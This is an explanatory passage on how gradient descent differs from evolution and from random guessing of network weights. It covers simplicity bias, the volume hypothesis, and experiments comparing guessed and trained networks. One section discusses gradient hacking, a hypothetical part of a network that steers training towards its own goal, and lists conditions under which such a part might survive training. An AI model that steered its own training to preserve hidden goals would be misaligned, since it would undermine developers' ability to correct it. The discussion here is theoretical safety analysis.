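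Language models can also pick up new patterns from a prompt while their weights stay fixed, which complicates the comparison further. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, prefers to compare gradient descent to evolution, so learning from a prompt would correspond to learning within a lifetime. Arguments that infer AI goals from human evolution depend partly on whether gradient descent is more like evolution or more like learning within a lifetime.

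### Credit and feedback

Natural selection gives each organism one result, its number of offspring, which reflects all of its genes and a good deal of luck. The effect of a single gene shows up only as an average across many organisms. Sexual reproduction helps by shuffling genes into new combinations, so several useful mutations can spread at once. Gradient descent instead gets a separate slope for every weight from the same batch of examples. Buckman describes backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates these slopes, as a vastly more efficient way of finding the update than natural selection.

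Evolution's feedback is also slow. In a simple model, a mutation that gives its carriers 1% more offspring takes about 1,400 generations, or some 35,000 years in humans, to spread from one individual in 1,000 to 999 in 1,000. This agrees with Yudkowsky's remark that even a pretty good mutation needs hundreds or thousands of generations before other mutations can reliably build on it. In training, the next step can build on an update immediately.

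Developers can also combine what a model learns from many examples into one set of weights, and they can change the training data, such as by adding examples of situations where the model behaves badly. An animal breeder with a similar problem might wait dozens of generations for helpful mutations to appear and spread, and those mutations might harm other traits. But if the score rewards the wrong thing, faster feedback will make the model better at the wrong thing sooner.

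### Would a harmful part survive training?

Selection keeps or discards a mutation as a whole. Suppose a mutation alters two parts of a network, and one alteration lowers the loss by 5 while the other raises it by 3. The total falls by 2, so selection keeps both. Gradient descent would make the useful alteration and move the other part in the opposite direction, so both changes would lower the loss.

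In *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post for the AI company Conjecture, Beren Millidge uses this difference to argue that gradient descent would remove harmful parts that mutation and selection might leave alone. He considers a gradient hacker, a hypothetical part of a network that steers training towards its own goal instead of a lower loss. This part can affect the loss only through the network's answer, and the weights connecting it to that answer will generally have slopes that gradient descent can follow.

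Suppose the part has strength h, its output passes through a connection of strength c, and it adds (c × h)² to the loss. If both strengths are 1, the loss has a slope of 2 with respect to each, so one update of step size 0.1 cuts each strength to 0.8 and the added loss from 1 to 0.41. Gradient descent weakens the part and its connection at the same time. Millidge adds that it would disrupt the part's inputs and make the rest of the network less sensitive to its output.

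In its ideal form, gradient descent also keeps no record of earlier steps, so having lowered the loss in the past doesn't protect a part of the model from change. It uses only the slope at the current weights, so it can step to a nearby point where the loss is much higher. A mutation search would reject that step because it tests the loss at the new position.

For example, suppose a network has two copies of a part with strengths a and b, both equal to 1, and the loss is (a + b)² + 1000 × (a − b)². Lowering both strengths would reduce the loss, but the second term heavily penalises any mismatch. Independent random changes of about 0.1 typically alter the first term by about 0.6 and raise the second by about 20, so selection rejects more than 90% of them. Gradient descent calculates a slope of 4 for each copy and lowers them together, which avoids the penalty. With mutations of about 0.001,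 the penalty is usually smaller than the change in the first term, so it protects the copies from change much less. This fits the finding that mutation and selection approach gradient descent as mutations shrink.

Even with tiny mutations, selection is slow to remove a minor fault. If one weight's slope is 1% of the length of the whole gradient, selection improves that weight by an average of about 0.004σ per try, while random mutation moves it by about 0.7σ. If the slope stays constant, the improvement takes about 31,000 tries to outweigh the randomness. Gradient descent on the full data has no such randomness and starts correcting the weight at the first step.

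Millidge bases his view on this kind of reasoning and on his own failed attempts to construct a gradient hacker by hand. He also lists ways real training falls short of the ideal. Developers often cap the size of the gradient, which could slow the removal of a part with very large weights. A part might raise the loss on some examples and lower it on others, so that its slopes cancel within a batch. A part in a very flat region could last for an entire training run. In reinforcement learning, the model's outputs can affect the data it trains on next, so a harmful part might also influence training that way.

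The argument also does not cover parts of a model that have no effect on the training loss, because the gradient does not change them. The same is true of a part that would do harm only in situations missing from the training data. Weight decay may still shrink both kinds of part.

Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* describes how a landscape might trap a search. In the story, a ball rolls down a hill beside a steep drop, with a small bump in between. The bump gets taller as the ball rolls, until the ball has no realistic chance of crossing it. Where two bumps push the ball in different directions, the more effective one determines where it goes next. So over time the ball ends up among features that are good at steering it, which Wentworth calls demons.

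Wentworth finds the same pattern in genes that bias sexual reproduction so that more offspring inherit them, even if this harms the species. Another example is a company whose managers choose projects that make them look good over ones that make money. Wentworth leaves open which conditions produce such feedback. A commenter on the Alignment Newsletter's summary suggests the idea resembles the familiar problem of local minima. Wentworth thinks demons differ because they require selection among bumps, which an ordinary local minimum does not.

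A small numerical model shows how a trap of this kind can form under noisy gradient descent. Its loss is

−x₀ + 0.0025 × (x₁ × pattern₁ + … + x₁₆ × pattern₁₆)

where each pattern is a sum of sine waves that makes repeating hills across the landscape. The search can lower the first term forever by raising x₀. Each of the other variables sets the strength of one pattern. If a pattern deflects the search in a direction that increases its own strength, it will deflect the search even more later on. In one run with steps of fixed length, x₀ rose steadily for about 2,500 steps. A self-reinforcing combination of patterns then took hold, and by about step 4,000 the search was stuck in a valley.

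The feedback is part of the model's design, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a neural network. Some random choices of patterns do not trap the search. It is also unclear how much selection matters, because the search can get stuck even with only one pattern, where it may just run into the first ridge it meets.

Millidge's and Wentworth's arguments are compatible. Gradient descent can remove a harmful part if a downhill path leads to its removal, but the part may survive if every path to its removal first goes uphill. Cai and colleagues found that language-model training always had some directions that curved downhill, which makes it unlikely that training would get completely stuck. But those directions need not lead to the removal of any particular part, so the finding does not settle whether a harmful part could persist.

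### How both differ from guess and check

Natural selection and gradient descent are still much closer to each other than to guess and check. Both build on an existing design and depend on partial solutions being rewarded, whereas guess and check starts over with each guess. Its chance of finding a particular solution therefore depends only on how it generates guesses, not on whether a series of small improvements leads there.

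When a feature does not affect the score, guess and check picks it at random, while full-batch gradient descent without weight decay leaves it where it started. Natural selection falls between the two, because mutation and luck gradually shift the feature away from its starting point.

Given unlimited time, some hill climbers would lose this dependence on the past. Whitelam and colleagues point out that if a search sometimes accepts harmful mutations, the probability that it is at a given setting eventually depends only on the loss there. Within a bounded range of weights, settings with equal loss then become equally likely, as they are when guess and check draws evenly from that range. But this can take impractically long when regions of high loss separate the solutions. With k = 1,000, the value in one of their experiments, the search would accept a mutation that raises the loss by 0.02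 only about once in 500 million tries.

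## Why do randomly chosen weights not give random behaviour?

Guess and check can give every setting of a network's weights an equal chance and still produce some behaviours far more often than others. This is because many settings can give the same function, meaning the same output for every possible input, and some functions have far more settings than others. In the networks researchers have studied, the most common functions tend to be simple.

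In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis use "parameter-function map" to mean the mapping from a network's weights to the function it computes. A function's volume is the probability that weights drawn from a given distribution produce that function.

### Counting 27 networks

In a very small network, every setting can be checked. Suppose a single unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above 0, and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 settings. There are four possible input pairs and two possible outputs for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions.

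| Function | Settings | Chance with an even draw of weights | Chance with an even draw of functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 | 44.4% | 6.25% |
| Always 1 | 4 | 14.8% | 6.25% |
| Each of 11 others, including "and" and "or" | 1 | 3.7% | 6.25% |
| Each of the last three, including exclusive-or | 0 | 0% | 6.25% |

Choosing weights uniformly at random gives a constant output in 16 of 27 cases (59%), compared with 2 of 16 (12.5%) when choosing functions uniformly at random. "Always 0" is so common because many changes to the weights leave that output unchanged. When b is −1, the sum rises above 0 only if both inputs and both other weights are 1, so eight of the nine settings with b = −1 give "always 0". The other four settings that give "always 0" have b = 0 and no positive weight.

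Exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, never appears, whatever the weights. It would need b to be at most 0, and both w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be above 0. But then their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is above 0. Because b is at most 0, w₁ + w₂ + b is also above 0, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

The same imbalance appears among networks that fit training data. Suppose the training data contain only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0), both with output 0. Four functions fit these data. Together they have 15 settings, 12 of which produce "always 0". Guess and check therefore returns "always 0" in 80% of runs, whereas an even draw from the four functions would return it in 25%. In general, the probability that guess and check returns a particular fitting function is that function's volume divided by the total volume of all the functions that fit.

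### An even draw of what?

Both draws in the table are random, but one gives constant behaviour nearly five times as often as the other. "Random" is therefore ambiguous until we specify whether the draw is uniform over functions or over weights. The principle of indifference, under which we assign equal probability to possibilities we have no reason to tell apart, does not determine which to use.

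The probability of each function also depends on the unit's output rule and the distribution of the weights. If the unit outputs 1 when the sum is at least 0, instead of above 0, the counts for the two constant functions swap, so "always 1" gets 12 settings and "always 0" gets 4. If the weights are drawn evenly from all values between −1 and 1, each constant function has a probability of 13/48, or about 54% for the two together. Constant functions are still favoured in both cases, but "always 0" is no longer more likely than "always 1". If weights can be any number, they can't be drawn evenly, because no probability distribution is uniform over an infinite range. Researchers usually draw them from the distribution used to set a network's starting weights, often a bell curve.

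*Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Berchenko, 2024) distinguishes constructing a function at random from sampling one at random. Building a complex object through a series of random choices usually produces some objects more often than others, even if the options at each step are equally likely. A network with random weights is built this way.

His analysis of deep networks shows how the imbalance can become extreme. Suppose each layer has two units that replace negative sums with zero, and there are no constant terms like b. Each layer after the first has four weights, which are all negative with probability 1/16. When that happens, the layer outputs zero for every input, and so do all the layers after it. With 100 layers, more than 99% of random networks would give the same output for every input.

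### Simpler functions have more volume

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the imbalance in a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two layers of 40 units and a single output of 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. The researchers drew up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up. Some functions came up many times. If every function were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in 10 billion draws would be less than one in a billion billion. Based on a curve fitted to the counts, the researchers estimated that the most common function has a probability of about 1%.

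They also measured the complexity of each function by writing its 128 outputs as a string of zeros and ones and seeing how far a standard method could compress it. A string of 128 zeros compresses to almost nothing, while a patternless string hardly compresses at all. This stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the string, which no algorithm can calculate in general. All the high-probability functions had low complexity, in line with a formula from information theory:

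probability of a function ≤ 2^(c − a × complexity)

where a and c are constants for the network's design. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have. The theory behind the formula does not prove that a network has any bias, only that a bias would take this form, so the evidence for the bias is the counting. The researchers estimated that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is an extrapolation, since 10 billion draws can reveal only about ten. They found a similar relation in a larger image network, using its labels for 1,000 photographs.

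The formula gives only an upper limit on a function's probability, so a simple function can still be rare. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) proves that the functions of random deep networks are insensitive to large changes in their inputs, and notes that not all simple functions are likely. For example, the rule "output 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1" is simple but unlikely, because changing any single input reverses its output. With two inputs, this rule is exclusive-or.

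A rule's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it, since the rule may be short in one language and long in another. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats this choice of language as part of the inductive bias. It also criticises researchers for calling some mathematical property "simplicity" and then using the name to suggest that preferring it is an application of Occam's razor, the principle of favouring simpler explanations. The measured bias is the same whatever the property is called, but whether it helps a network generalise depends on whether real tasks are simple in the same sense.

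### When the bias is too weak

*A brief note on simplicity bias* points out that a typical draw may be complex even if each simple function is more likely than each complex one. This is because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Suppose the probability of a function falls as 2^(−0.8 × complexity). A function of complexity 100 is then 2^64 times less likely than one of complexity 20, but there are about 2^80 times as many of them, so a draw is about 65,000 times more likely to have complexity 100 than 20. If the probability instead halved with every bit, the two effects would cancel, and both levels would be equally likely.

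Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found this cancellation in practice in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*. They used the same 128 inputs but a ten-layer network, and varied the spread of the distribution from which they drew its starting weights. With a spread of 1, random draws gave every level of complexity about equally often. With a spread of 8, the network was in what physicists call a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs tend to grow from layer to layer. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions outnumbered them by even more, so most draws were complex.

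The researchers then trained both versions with a variant of SGD on 64 of the inputs, until they fitted those perfectly, and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the chaotic version made many more mistakes. It typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the other version's most common result was typically simpler than the target. When the target was very complex, both did badly. A learner that chose uniformly at random from all the functions that fitted the data did no better than chance, because there were 2^64 such functions and nearly all were patternless on the remaining inputs.

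Image networks also generalised worse at larger spreads and greater depths. This is fairly strong evidence that the bias matters, because the researchers changed its strength instead of only observing it. But changing the spread also changes where training starts, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of volume. These experiments used units with a smooth S-shaped rule called tanh. But in networks whose units replace negative sums with zero, the spread had hardly any effect on the bias. Mingard and colleagues add that SGD may contribute useful biases of its own, and think such biases probably account for much of the recent progress in large models like GPT-4.

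### How much data guessing needs

A bias towards simple functions also leads to a mathematical guarantee for guess and check. Let p be the probability that one random guess gives exactly the target function. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that the network it returns has an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training examples is greater than

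(log(1/p) + 3 × log(2/δ)) / ε

The logarithms are natural ones, and the error rate is for new inputs from the same source as the training data.

The data needed grow only like log(1/p) because a bad network's chance of fitting every example shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The target function fits any training set, so by the 1/p rule the search makes at most about 1/p guesses on average before it stops. A bad network, meaning one with an error rate of at least ε, fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and fits N of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). The chance that any of the 1/p guesses is a bad network that fits all N examples is therefore at most about (1/p) × e^(−εN). To keep this below δ, N has to exceed (log(1/p) + log(1/δ)) / ε. The full formula requires slightly more data because the search sometimes makes more than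 1/p guesses.

For example, if p is 1 in 2^100, the same as the chance of guessing the panel of 100 switches, about 1,700 examples are enough for an error rate below 5% with 99% probability. Halving p requires only 14 more.

The guarantee is useless if every function is equally likely to be drawn. With M possible inputs, p is then 1 in 2^M, so log(1/p) is about 0.69M. For any error rate below 69%, the formula then requires more examples than there are possible inputs.

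Drawing weights evenly can give a much larger p. Suppose a small network with 100 inputs and five hidden units, the units between input and output, computes the target function. A larger network with 1,000 hidden units will compute the same function if five of its hidden units have the small network's weights and the rest have a weight of zero on their connection to the output. The weights going into the rest can be anything, so only 1,500 of the larger network's 101,000 weights need particular values. If each weight can take 256 values, the formula gives about 167,000 examples for the same 5% error rate, compared with 11 million if every weight had to be right.

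This argument assumes that a small network can reproduce the labels perfectly, which may not be true of real data. Berchenko proved a similar result for random logic circuits made of "and" and "or" gates. In his example, the learner sees a million images, each with 784 black or white pixels. Guessing circuits until one fits avoids overfitting if the target needs at most hundreds of thousands of gates.

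The theorem from Buzaglo and colleagues also implies that, among the weights that fit the data, the share with a high error rate usually shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows. This is a version of the volume hypothesis, the claim that most of the volume of weights that fit the training data also generalises well. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, regard the hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. They point out that which networks generalise well depends on the target as well as the training set. These guarantees apply only to guess and check, so we need experiments to find out whether gradient descent returns similar functions.

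### The chance of drawing a trained network

Counting draws works only for tiny networks, because random draws would never produce the same larger network twice. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead start from a trained network and estimate the size of the region around it in weight space where the model behaves almost the same. They pick a random direction, find how far the weights can move that way before the model's predictions change by more than a small threshold, and repeat this in many directions. They then calculate the probability, which they call the local volume, that a draw from the distribution of starting weights would land in that region.

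The region's volume is hard to estimate because volume in n dimensions grows with the nth power of distance. With 1,000 weights, a direction in which the region extends 10% further contributes about 10^41 times as much volume. A few rare directions can therefore account for nearly all of it. An earlier method picked directions evenly, so it almost always missed them. According to Scherlis and Belrose, its estimates are very likely millions of orders of magnitude too small. They improved on it by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They found those directions in large networks using the record of recent gradient sizes that the Adam optimizer already keeps.

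For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimated a probability of 1 in 10^360,000,000. The true probability could be much larger, because the new method may still miss long directions. It is very unlikely to be much smaller, since the chance of overestimating by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m.

They also compared two image networks with 3.4 million weights each. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by also rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. Both reached a low training loss, but the poisoned network generalised worse and had a smaller local volume. The difference in volume appeared even when the researchers measured behaviour only on ordinary training images, where the two networks performed alike. So local volume might help detect poor generalisation that the training loss does not reveal.

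The comparison is limited, because the researchers made one network generalise badly on purpose. The poisoned network had the larger local volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, when its performance on new images also became much worse. Local volume generally shrinks as a network learns, so a large volume can also mean that a network has learned little. Scherlis and Belrose call their results broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, but they doubt its strongest form, in which the chance that training produces a given set of weights depends only on the loss of those weights and their probability under the starting distribution.

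Local volume also covers only the region around one setting of the weights, not every setting that gives the same function. Swapping two hidden units and their connections leaves the function unchanged but moves the network to a different point in weight space. A layer of 1,000 units has more than 10^2,500 such rearrangements. Counting them would change an exponent of 360 million only slightly, but unrelated settings that happen to give the same behaviour could add more, and the method does not count those.

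## Do networks found by guessing generalise as well as trained ones?

In most experiments, networks found by guess and check generalise far better than chance, but with few training examples they do clearly worse than networks trained by gradient descent. The gap tends to narrow as the training set grows, and at larger sizes some studies find that typical guessed networks match or beat trained ones. The network's width and depth and the details of training also affect the comparison, which helps explain why researchers have reached opposite conclusions.

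### Comparing the methods function by function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared how often training and guessing arrive at the same function. They trained a network with two layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They identified each function by its answers on 100 test images, so there were 2^100 possible functions. They then trained the network a million times from random starting weights and counted how often each function came up.

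The researchers couldn't rely on actual guessing, because a function that answered by coin flips would fit 10,000 labels about once in 10^3,010 tries. They used a mathematical shortcut instead. In a very wide network with random weights, the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint bell curve, in which similar inputs tend to get similar outputs. Once the outputs for the training images are fixed, a formula can describe the resulting distribution of outputs for the test images. The researchers drew a million sets of test answers from this distribution.

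The trained networks got 1.88% of the test images wrong on average, and the simulated guesses got 1.61% wrong. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the guesses. For the most common functions, the probability of reaching a function by training was typically within a factor of ten of the probability of guessing it, although the average function has a probability of only about 1 in 10^30. The researchers concluded that most of the network's inductive bias is present before training starts.

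The agreement is less surprising than the number of functions suggests. The researchers also found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so a function's probability is roughly the product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. If the two methods agree on which of the 100 images are hard, they will therefore mostly agree on the probabilities of all 2^100 functions.

They found similar agreement with other optimisers and on clothing pictures, film reviews and a small set of ionosphere measurements. But training details still affected the results. With Adam, average error on the digits was 1.13% for batches of 32 images, 2.20% for batches of 128 and 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the step size for batches of 512 lowered the error to 2.14%, and the most common functions then had almost the same probabilities as with batches of 128. With a squared-error loss,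 by contrast, networks trained with larger batches generalised better. Among the optimisers, Adam's results resembled Adagrad's, and RMSprop's resembled Adadelta's, but the two pairs differed noticeably. The researchers call these second-order effects, though Adam's error in the first comparison was more than twice as high with batches of 512 as with batches of 32.

They explain the agreement in terms of each function's basin of attraction, which is the set of starting weights from which training leads to that function. If one function has billions of times the volume of another, it will probably have a much larger basin too, even if training distorts the proportions. They compare this to a finding about RNA, a molecule whose sequence determines how it folds: evolution reaches different folded shapes with probabilities roughly proportional to how often random sequences produce them.

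If this explanation is right, the agreement should weaken when volumes are more equal. The researchers tested this by randomising 20% of the training labels, which weakened the bias towards low-error functions. The functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of the guesses, but only 24.3% of the training runs. Average error was 5.80% for guessing and 13.4% for training, so here the search made generalisation worse.

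The study's main weakness is that its shortcut is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The researchers used wide layers to stay close to that limit, but they cite other work that approximated random sampling in finite-width networks and found larger differences.

### Poisoned networks and the volume hypothesis

Before Scherlis and Belrose studied their poisoned network, which they had partly trained to give wrong answers, Huang, Emam and colleagues had trained networks of this kind for *Understanding Generalization Through Visualizations* (2020). Their poisoned networks fitted the real training data almost perfectly but had a test accuracy below 53%, compared with 98.5% for a normally trained network. Ordinary training avoided these bad solutions even though they lay close to good ones in weight space.

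One possible explanation is that gradient descent steers away from bad solutions. Another is that bad solutions occupy so little of weight space that almost any search would miss them. Huang and colleagues suggested that bad solutions might have less volume than good ones. The poisoned networks don't show which explanation is right, because the researchers deliberately searched for them, and a deliberate search can find even very rare solutions.

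Chiang, Ni and colleagues developed this idea into the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2022). They argued that solutions that generalise well fill most of the volume at low training loss, so any bias SGD adds is secondary. To test this, they found small networks by guess and check and compared them with trained networks of similar loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights. The two had similar test accuracy. They also reported that guessing improved as networks got wider.

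### Guessing with a handful of images

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the apparent tie to the starting weights. In one experiment, they gave a small image network 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, and used each method to find 2,000 networks that classified all 16 correctly. When they drew the starting weights uniformly from between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With standard starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while guessing's hardly changed.

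Large starting weights made training stop too early. With two possible answers, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct answer's output minus the wrong one's. The slope of the loss with respect to m has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is about 0.27 when m is 1 but about 0.000000002 when m is 20. Large weights produce large outputs, so the slope almost disappears once the network classifies every image correctly. Multiplying the weights in all five layers of this network by five multiplies the outputs by 3,125, ignoring the constant terms. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because scaling the outputs doesn't change which one is highest.

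Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from 500 guessed networks that already fitted the training images. Average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. This is strong evidence against the volume hypothesis in this setting, because SGD started from typical random solutions and moved to better ones.

However, the two methods use different scores. Guess and check stops once the network classifies every training image correctly. SGD keeps lowering the loss after that, which tends to increase the margin, the distance an image would have to move before the network's answer changed. Some of SGD's advantage could therefore come from solving a stricter problem. To check this, Peleg and Hein compared guessed networks with SGD networks after a single pass of training, when their losses were similar. At the same adjusted loss, the SGD networks were still more accurate on average.

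They also varied the network's width, from 269 weights to 43,746. Wider networks generalised better when trained by SGD, but guessed networks generalised about as well at every width, and the chance of a guess fitting the training images also stayed about the same. This conflicts with the earlier report that guessed networks generalise better as width increases, which came from comparing networks within narrow bands of adjusted loss. Peleg and Hein adjusted the loss in a way that better reflects the margin, and within bands of that loss, wider guessed networks generalised worse. The average accuracy of guessed networks does not depend on either adjustment.

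Adding layers made guessed networks generalise worse, while networks trained with SGD either got worse or stayed the same. Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training images by chance. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the network's design. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks can generalise very well with enough data.

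These experiments used at most 32 training images, apart from some with 128 that showed the same trends. The sets were small because the number of guesses needed grows quickly with the number of images. Coin flips would match 16 labels once in about 65,000 tries and 32 labels once in about 4 billion.

### Width and depth in a simpler model

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a model simple enough for proofs. The task is to recover a table of numbers from incomplete information. For example, if the top row of a table is 2, 4, the bottom row starts with 3, and both rows are multiples of the same pattern, the missing number must be 6. A table whose rows are all multiples of one pattern has rank one. Without the assumption of rank one, the missing number could be anything. The experiments used tables with 25 entries and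 15 measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries, which leaves ten independent combinations of entries undetermined. A model generalises if it gets those ten right.

The model, called a matrix factorisation, builds its table by multiplying several tables of weights together. The model's depth is the number of weight tables, and its width is their inner size. Some versions also apply a simple function to the numbers between multiplications.

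The first theorem concerns width. As the width grows without limit,

P(generalises, given that it fits) − P(generalises) → 0

where both probabilities are for a random draw of the weights, and "fits" and "generalises" mean that the error is below a fixed threshold. A very wide model found by guess and check therefore generalises no better than one drawn without looking at the data. If the weights follow a bell curve, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√width. The theorem requires the function between multiplications to be antisymmetric, meaning that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output.

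A model that multiplies two tables of weights shows why. If the width is 1, every product has rank one, so three entries of a two-by-two product are enough to work out the fourth. If the width is large, each entry is a sum of many random products. The entries then behave like independent draws from a bell curve, so matching some of them gives no information about the others.

By contrast, Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that gradient descent on the two-table version generalises well with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows, given suitable measurements, small steps and very small starting weights. Small starting weights help because strong patterns grow first. In a simplified case, the product of two equal weights has to match a target s, and the step size is 0.1. While the weights are tiny, each step multiplies them by about 1 + 0.1s. After 50 steps, they have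 grown about 117-fold if the target is 1, but only about 1.6-fold if it is 0.1. As far as the researchers know, the two theorems together are the first proof that guessing can generalise worse than gradient descent.

The second theorem assumes that the target has rank one, that nothing is applied between multiplications, and that the overall size of the product is fixed. Under these conditions, the chance that a fitting guess generalises badly (has an error above a constant multiple of the training threshold) falls at least as fast as 1/depth. Multiplying many random tables stretches some directions more than others, and the differences compound. If each multiplication stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as another, the ratio after ten would be about 58. Deep random products are therefore close to rank one even before any guess is checked against the data. This helps because the target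 also has rank one, so the theorem does not imply that depth would help on other targets.

Experiments agreed with both theorems. Guessing generalised worse as networks got wider and better as they got deeper, while gradient descent generally did well at all sizes. The pattern also appeared with a function that is not antisymmetric, although gradient descent generalised less well there. The first theorem keeps the training threshold fixed as the width grows, so a strict enough threshold might still make guessing generalise at any given width.

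The depth result looks like the opposite of Peleg and Hein's because depth has different effects in the two models. Depth pushed random tables towards a simple form that matched the target, whereas Peleg and Hein's deeper image networks seemed to produce more complex functions. Whether depth helps guessing therefore depends on whether it makes random functions more like the target.

Theory can also favour guessing in wide networks, if there is enough data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the guarantee from Buzaglo and colleagues to weights that can take any value within a range. Suppose a small network with width w and depth d reproduces the target closely. If we guess a larger network, with width W and depth D, until it fits n examples, its error rate is with high probability at most about

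w × d × W × D / n

ignoring constants and logarithms. For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 inside a large one of width 1,000 and depth 10, the top of this fraction is 300,000, although the large network has about 10 million weights. The reason is the same as before, that one small solution corresponds to a large volume of settings in the bigger network. The difficulty with continuous weights is that any exact copy of the small network has zero volume, so Madhow and Wang had to show that slightly altered copies still work.

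This is compatible with Alexander and colleagues' theorem about width. The new bound grows with W, so for a fixed amount of data it eventually exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Madhow and Wang also allow some training labels to be wrong, but the bound then grows with the width times the share of wrong labels. At a width of 1,000, even 1% wrong labels would make it useless.

### Measuring volume without guessing

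Guessing becomes impractical with more than a few dozen examples, so later studies borrowed the Wang-Landau algorithm from physics. It estimates how many settings of the weights give each result, including results that random draws would almost never produce. Pakman and colleagues used it on networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1. They estimated how many settings gave each combination of training and test scores, where a score was the number of images classified correctly.

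The algorithm keeps a running estimate, g, of how many settings give each result. It starts with the same estimate for every result and takes a random walk through the weights:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and calculate the new result.
2. Accept the change with probability g(old result) / g(new result), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise, undo it.
3. Multiply g for the current result by a factor, which starts at about 2.7.

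Each visit to a result multiplies its estimate by a factor greater than 1, so the walk becomes less likely to return there. Once the walk has visited all the results about equally often, the algorithm replaces the factor with its square root, which makes later corrections smaller. At the end, the estimates are proportional to the true counts.

Suppose a million settings give result A and a thousand give result B. An ordinary random walk would spend a thousand times as long at A as at B. If the estimates of these counts have the right ratio, the walk that uses them accepts every proposed move from A to B but only one in a thousand from B to A, so it spends equal time at each. An even spread of visits is therefore a sign that the estimates are right.

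The researchers then find the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training data. The number of settings falls steeply above and below this accuracy, so guess and check would almost certainly return a network with about the same accuracy.

In *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this method for continuous weights to networks with up to a million weights. They treat each weight as a particle moving along a line, and entropy as a measure of how much of weight space gives a certain training loss and test result. At low training loss, the high-entropy networks, which are the typical ones, generally did better on test data than networks trained with SGD and other standard methods. They call this the high-entropy advantage. An earlier paper, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in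 a neural network* (2022), reported the same for a small network, with typical solutions improving as depth increased.

The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that it disappeared in one of the examples when the network was wide enough. This fits the other evidence that widening a network helps training more than it helps guessing.

The same approach may explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it starts to generalise. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares gradient descent to cooling a liquid so quickly that it hardens into a disordered glass. It reports an even larger high-entropy advantage in this setting and suggests that fast training can trap the network in a solution that generalises poorly, so the bias that gradient descent adds isn't always helpful.

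### Does more data close the gap?

Pakman and colleagues noticed that the studies with opposite results had used very different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein had mostly used up to 32 images, while Yang and colleagues had used much larger training sets. To explore the range in between, Pakman and colleagues measured typical random solutions for 30, 300 and 600 training images. The images came from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, with ten categories in each. Their base network had 75,958 weights, and they also tried a deeper and a wider one. They compared the random solutions with networks of the same designs trained by SGD and by full gradient descent, which uses all the training images at every step.

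For the base network on MNIST, the test accuracy of a typical random solution rose from 28.5% with 30 training images to 66.6% with 300 and 75.0% with 600. Full gradient descent reached 58.7%, 83.2% and 88.5% with the same numbers of images. Picking among the ten categories at random would score 10%, so the random solutions generalised somewhat even with 30 images. The table shows how many percentage points higher the trained networks scored, first for full gradient descent and then for SGD.

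| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 / 27.4 | 16.6 / 11.7 | 13.5 / 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 / 16.7 | 8.3 / 6.5 | 12.6 / 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 / 27.1 | 15.4 / 14.9 | 11.9 / 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 / 24.6 | 14.4 / 7.3 | 9.1 / 8.4 |
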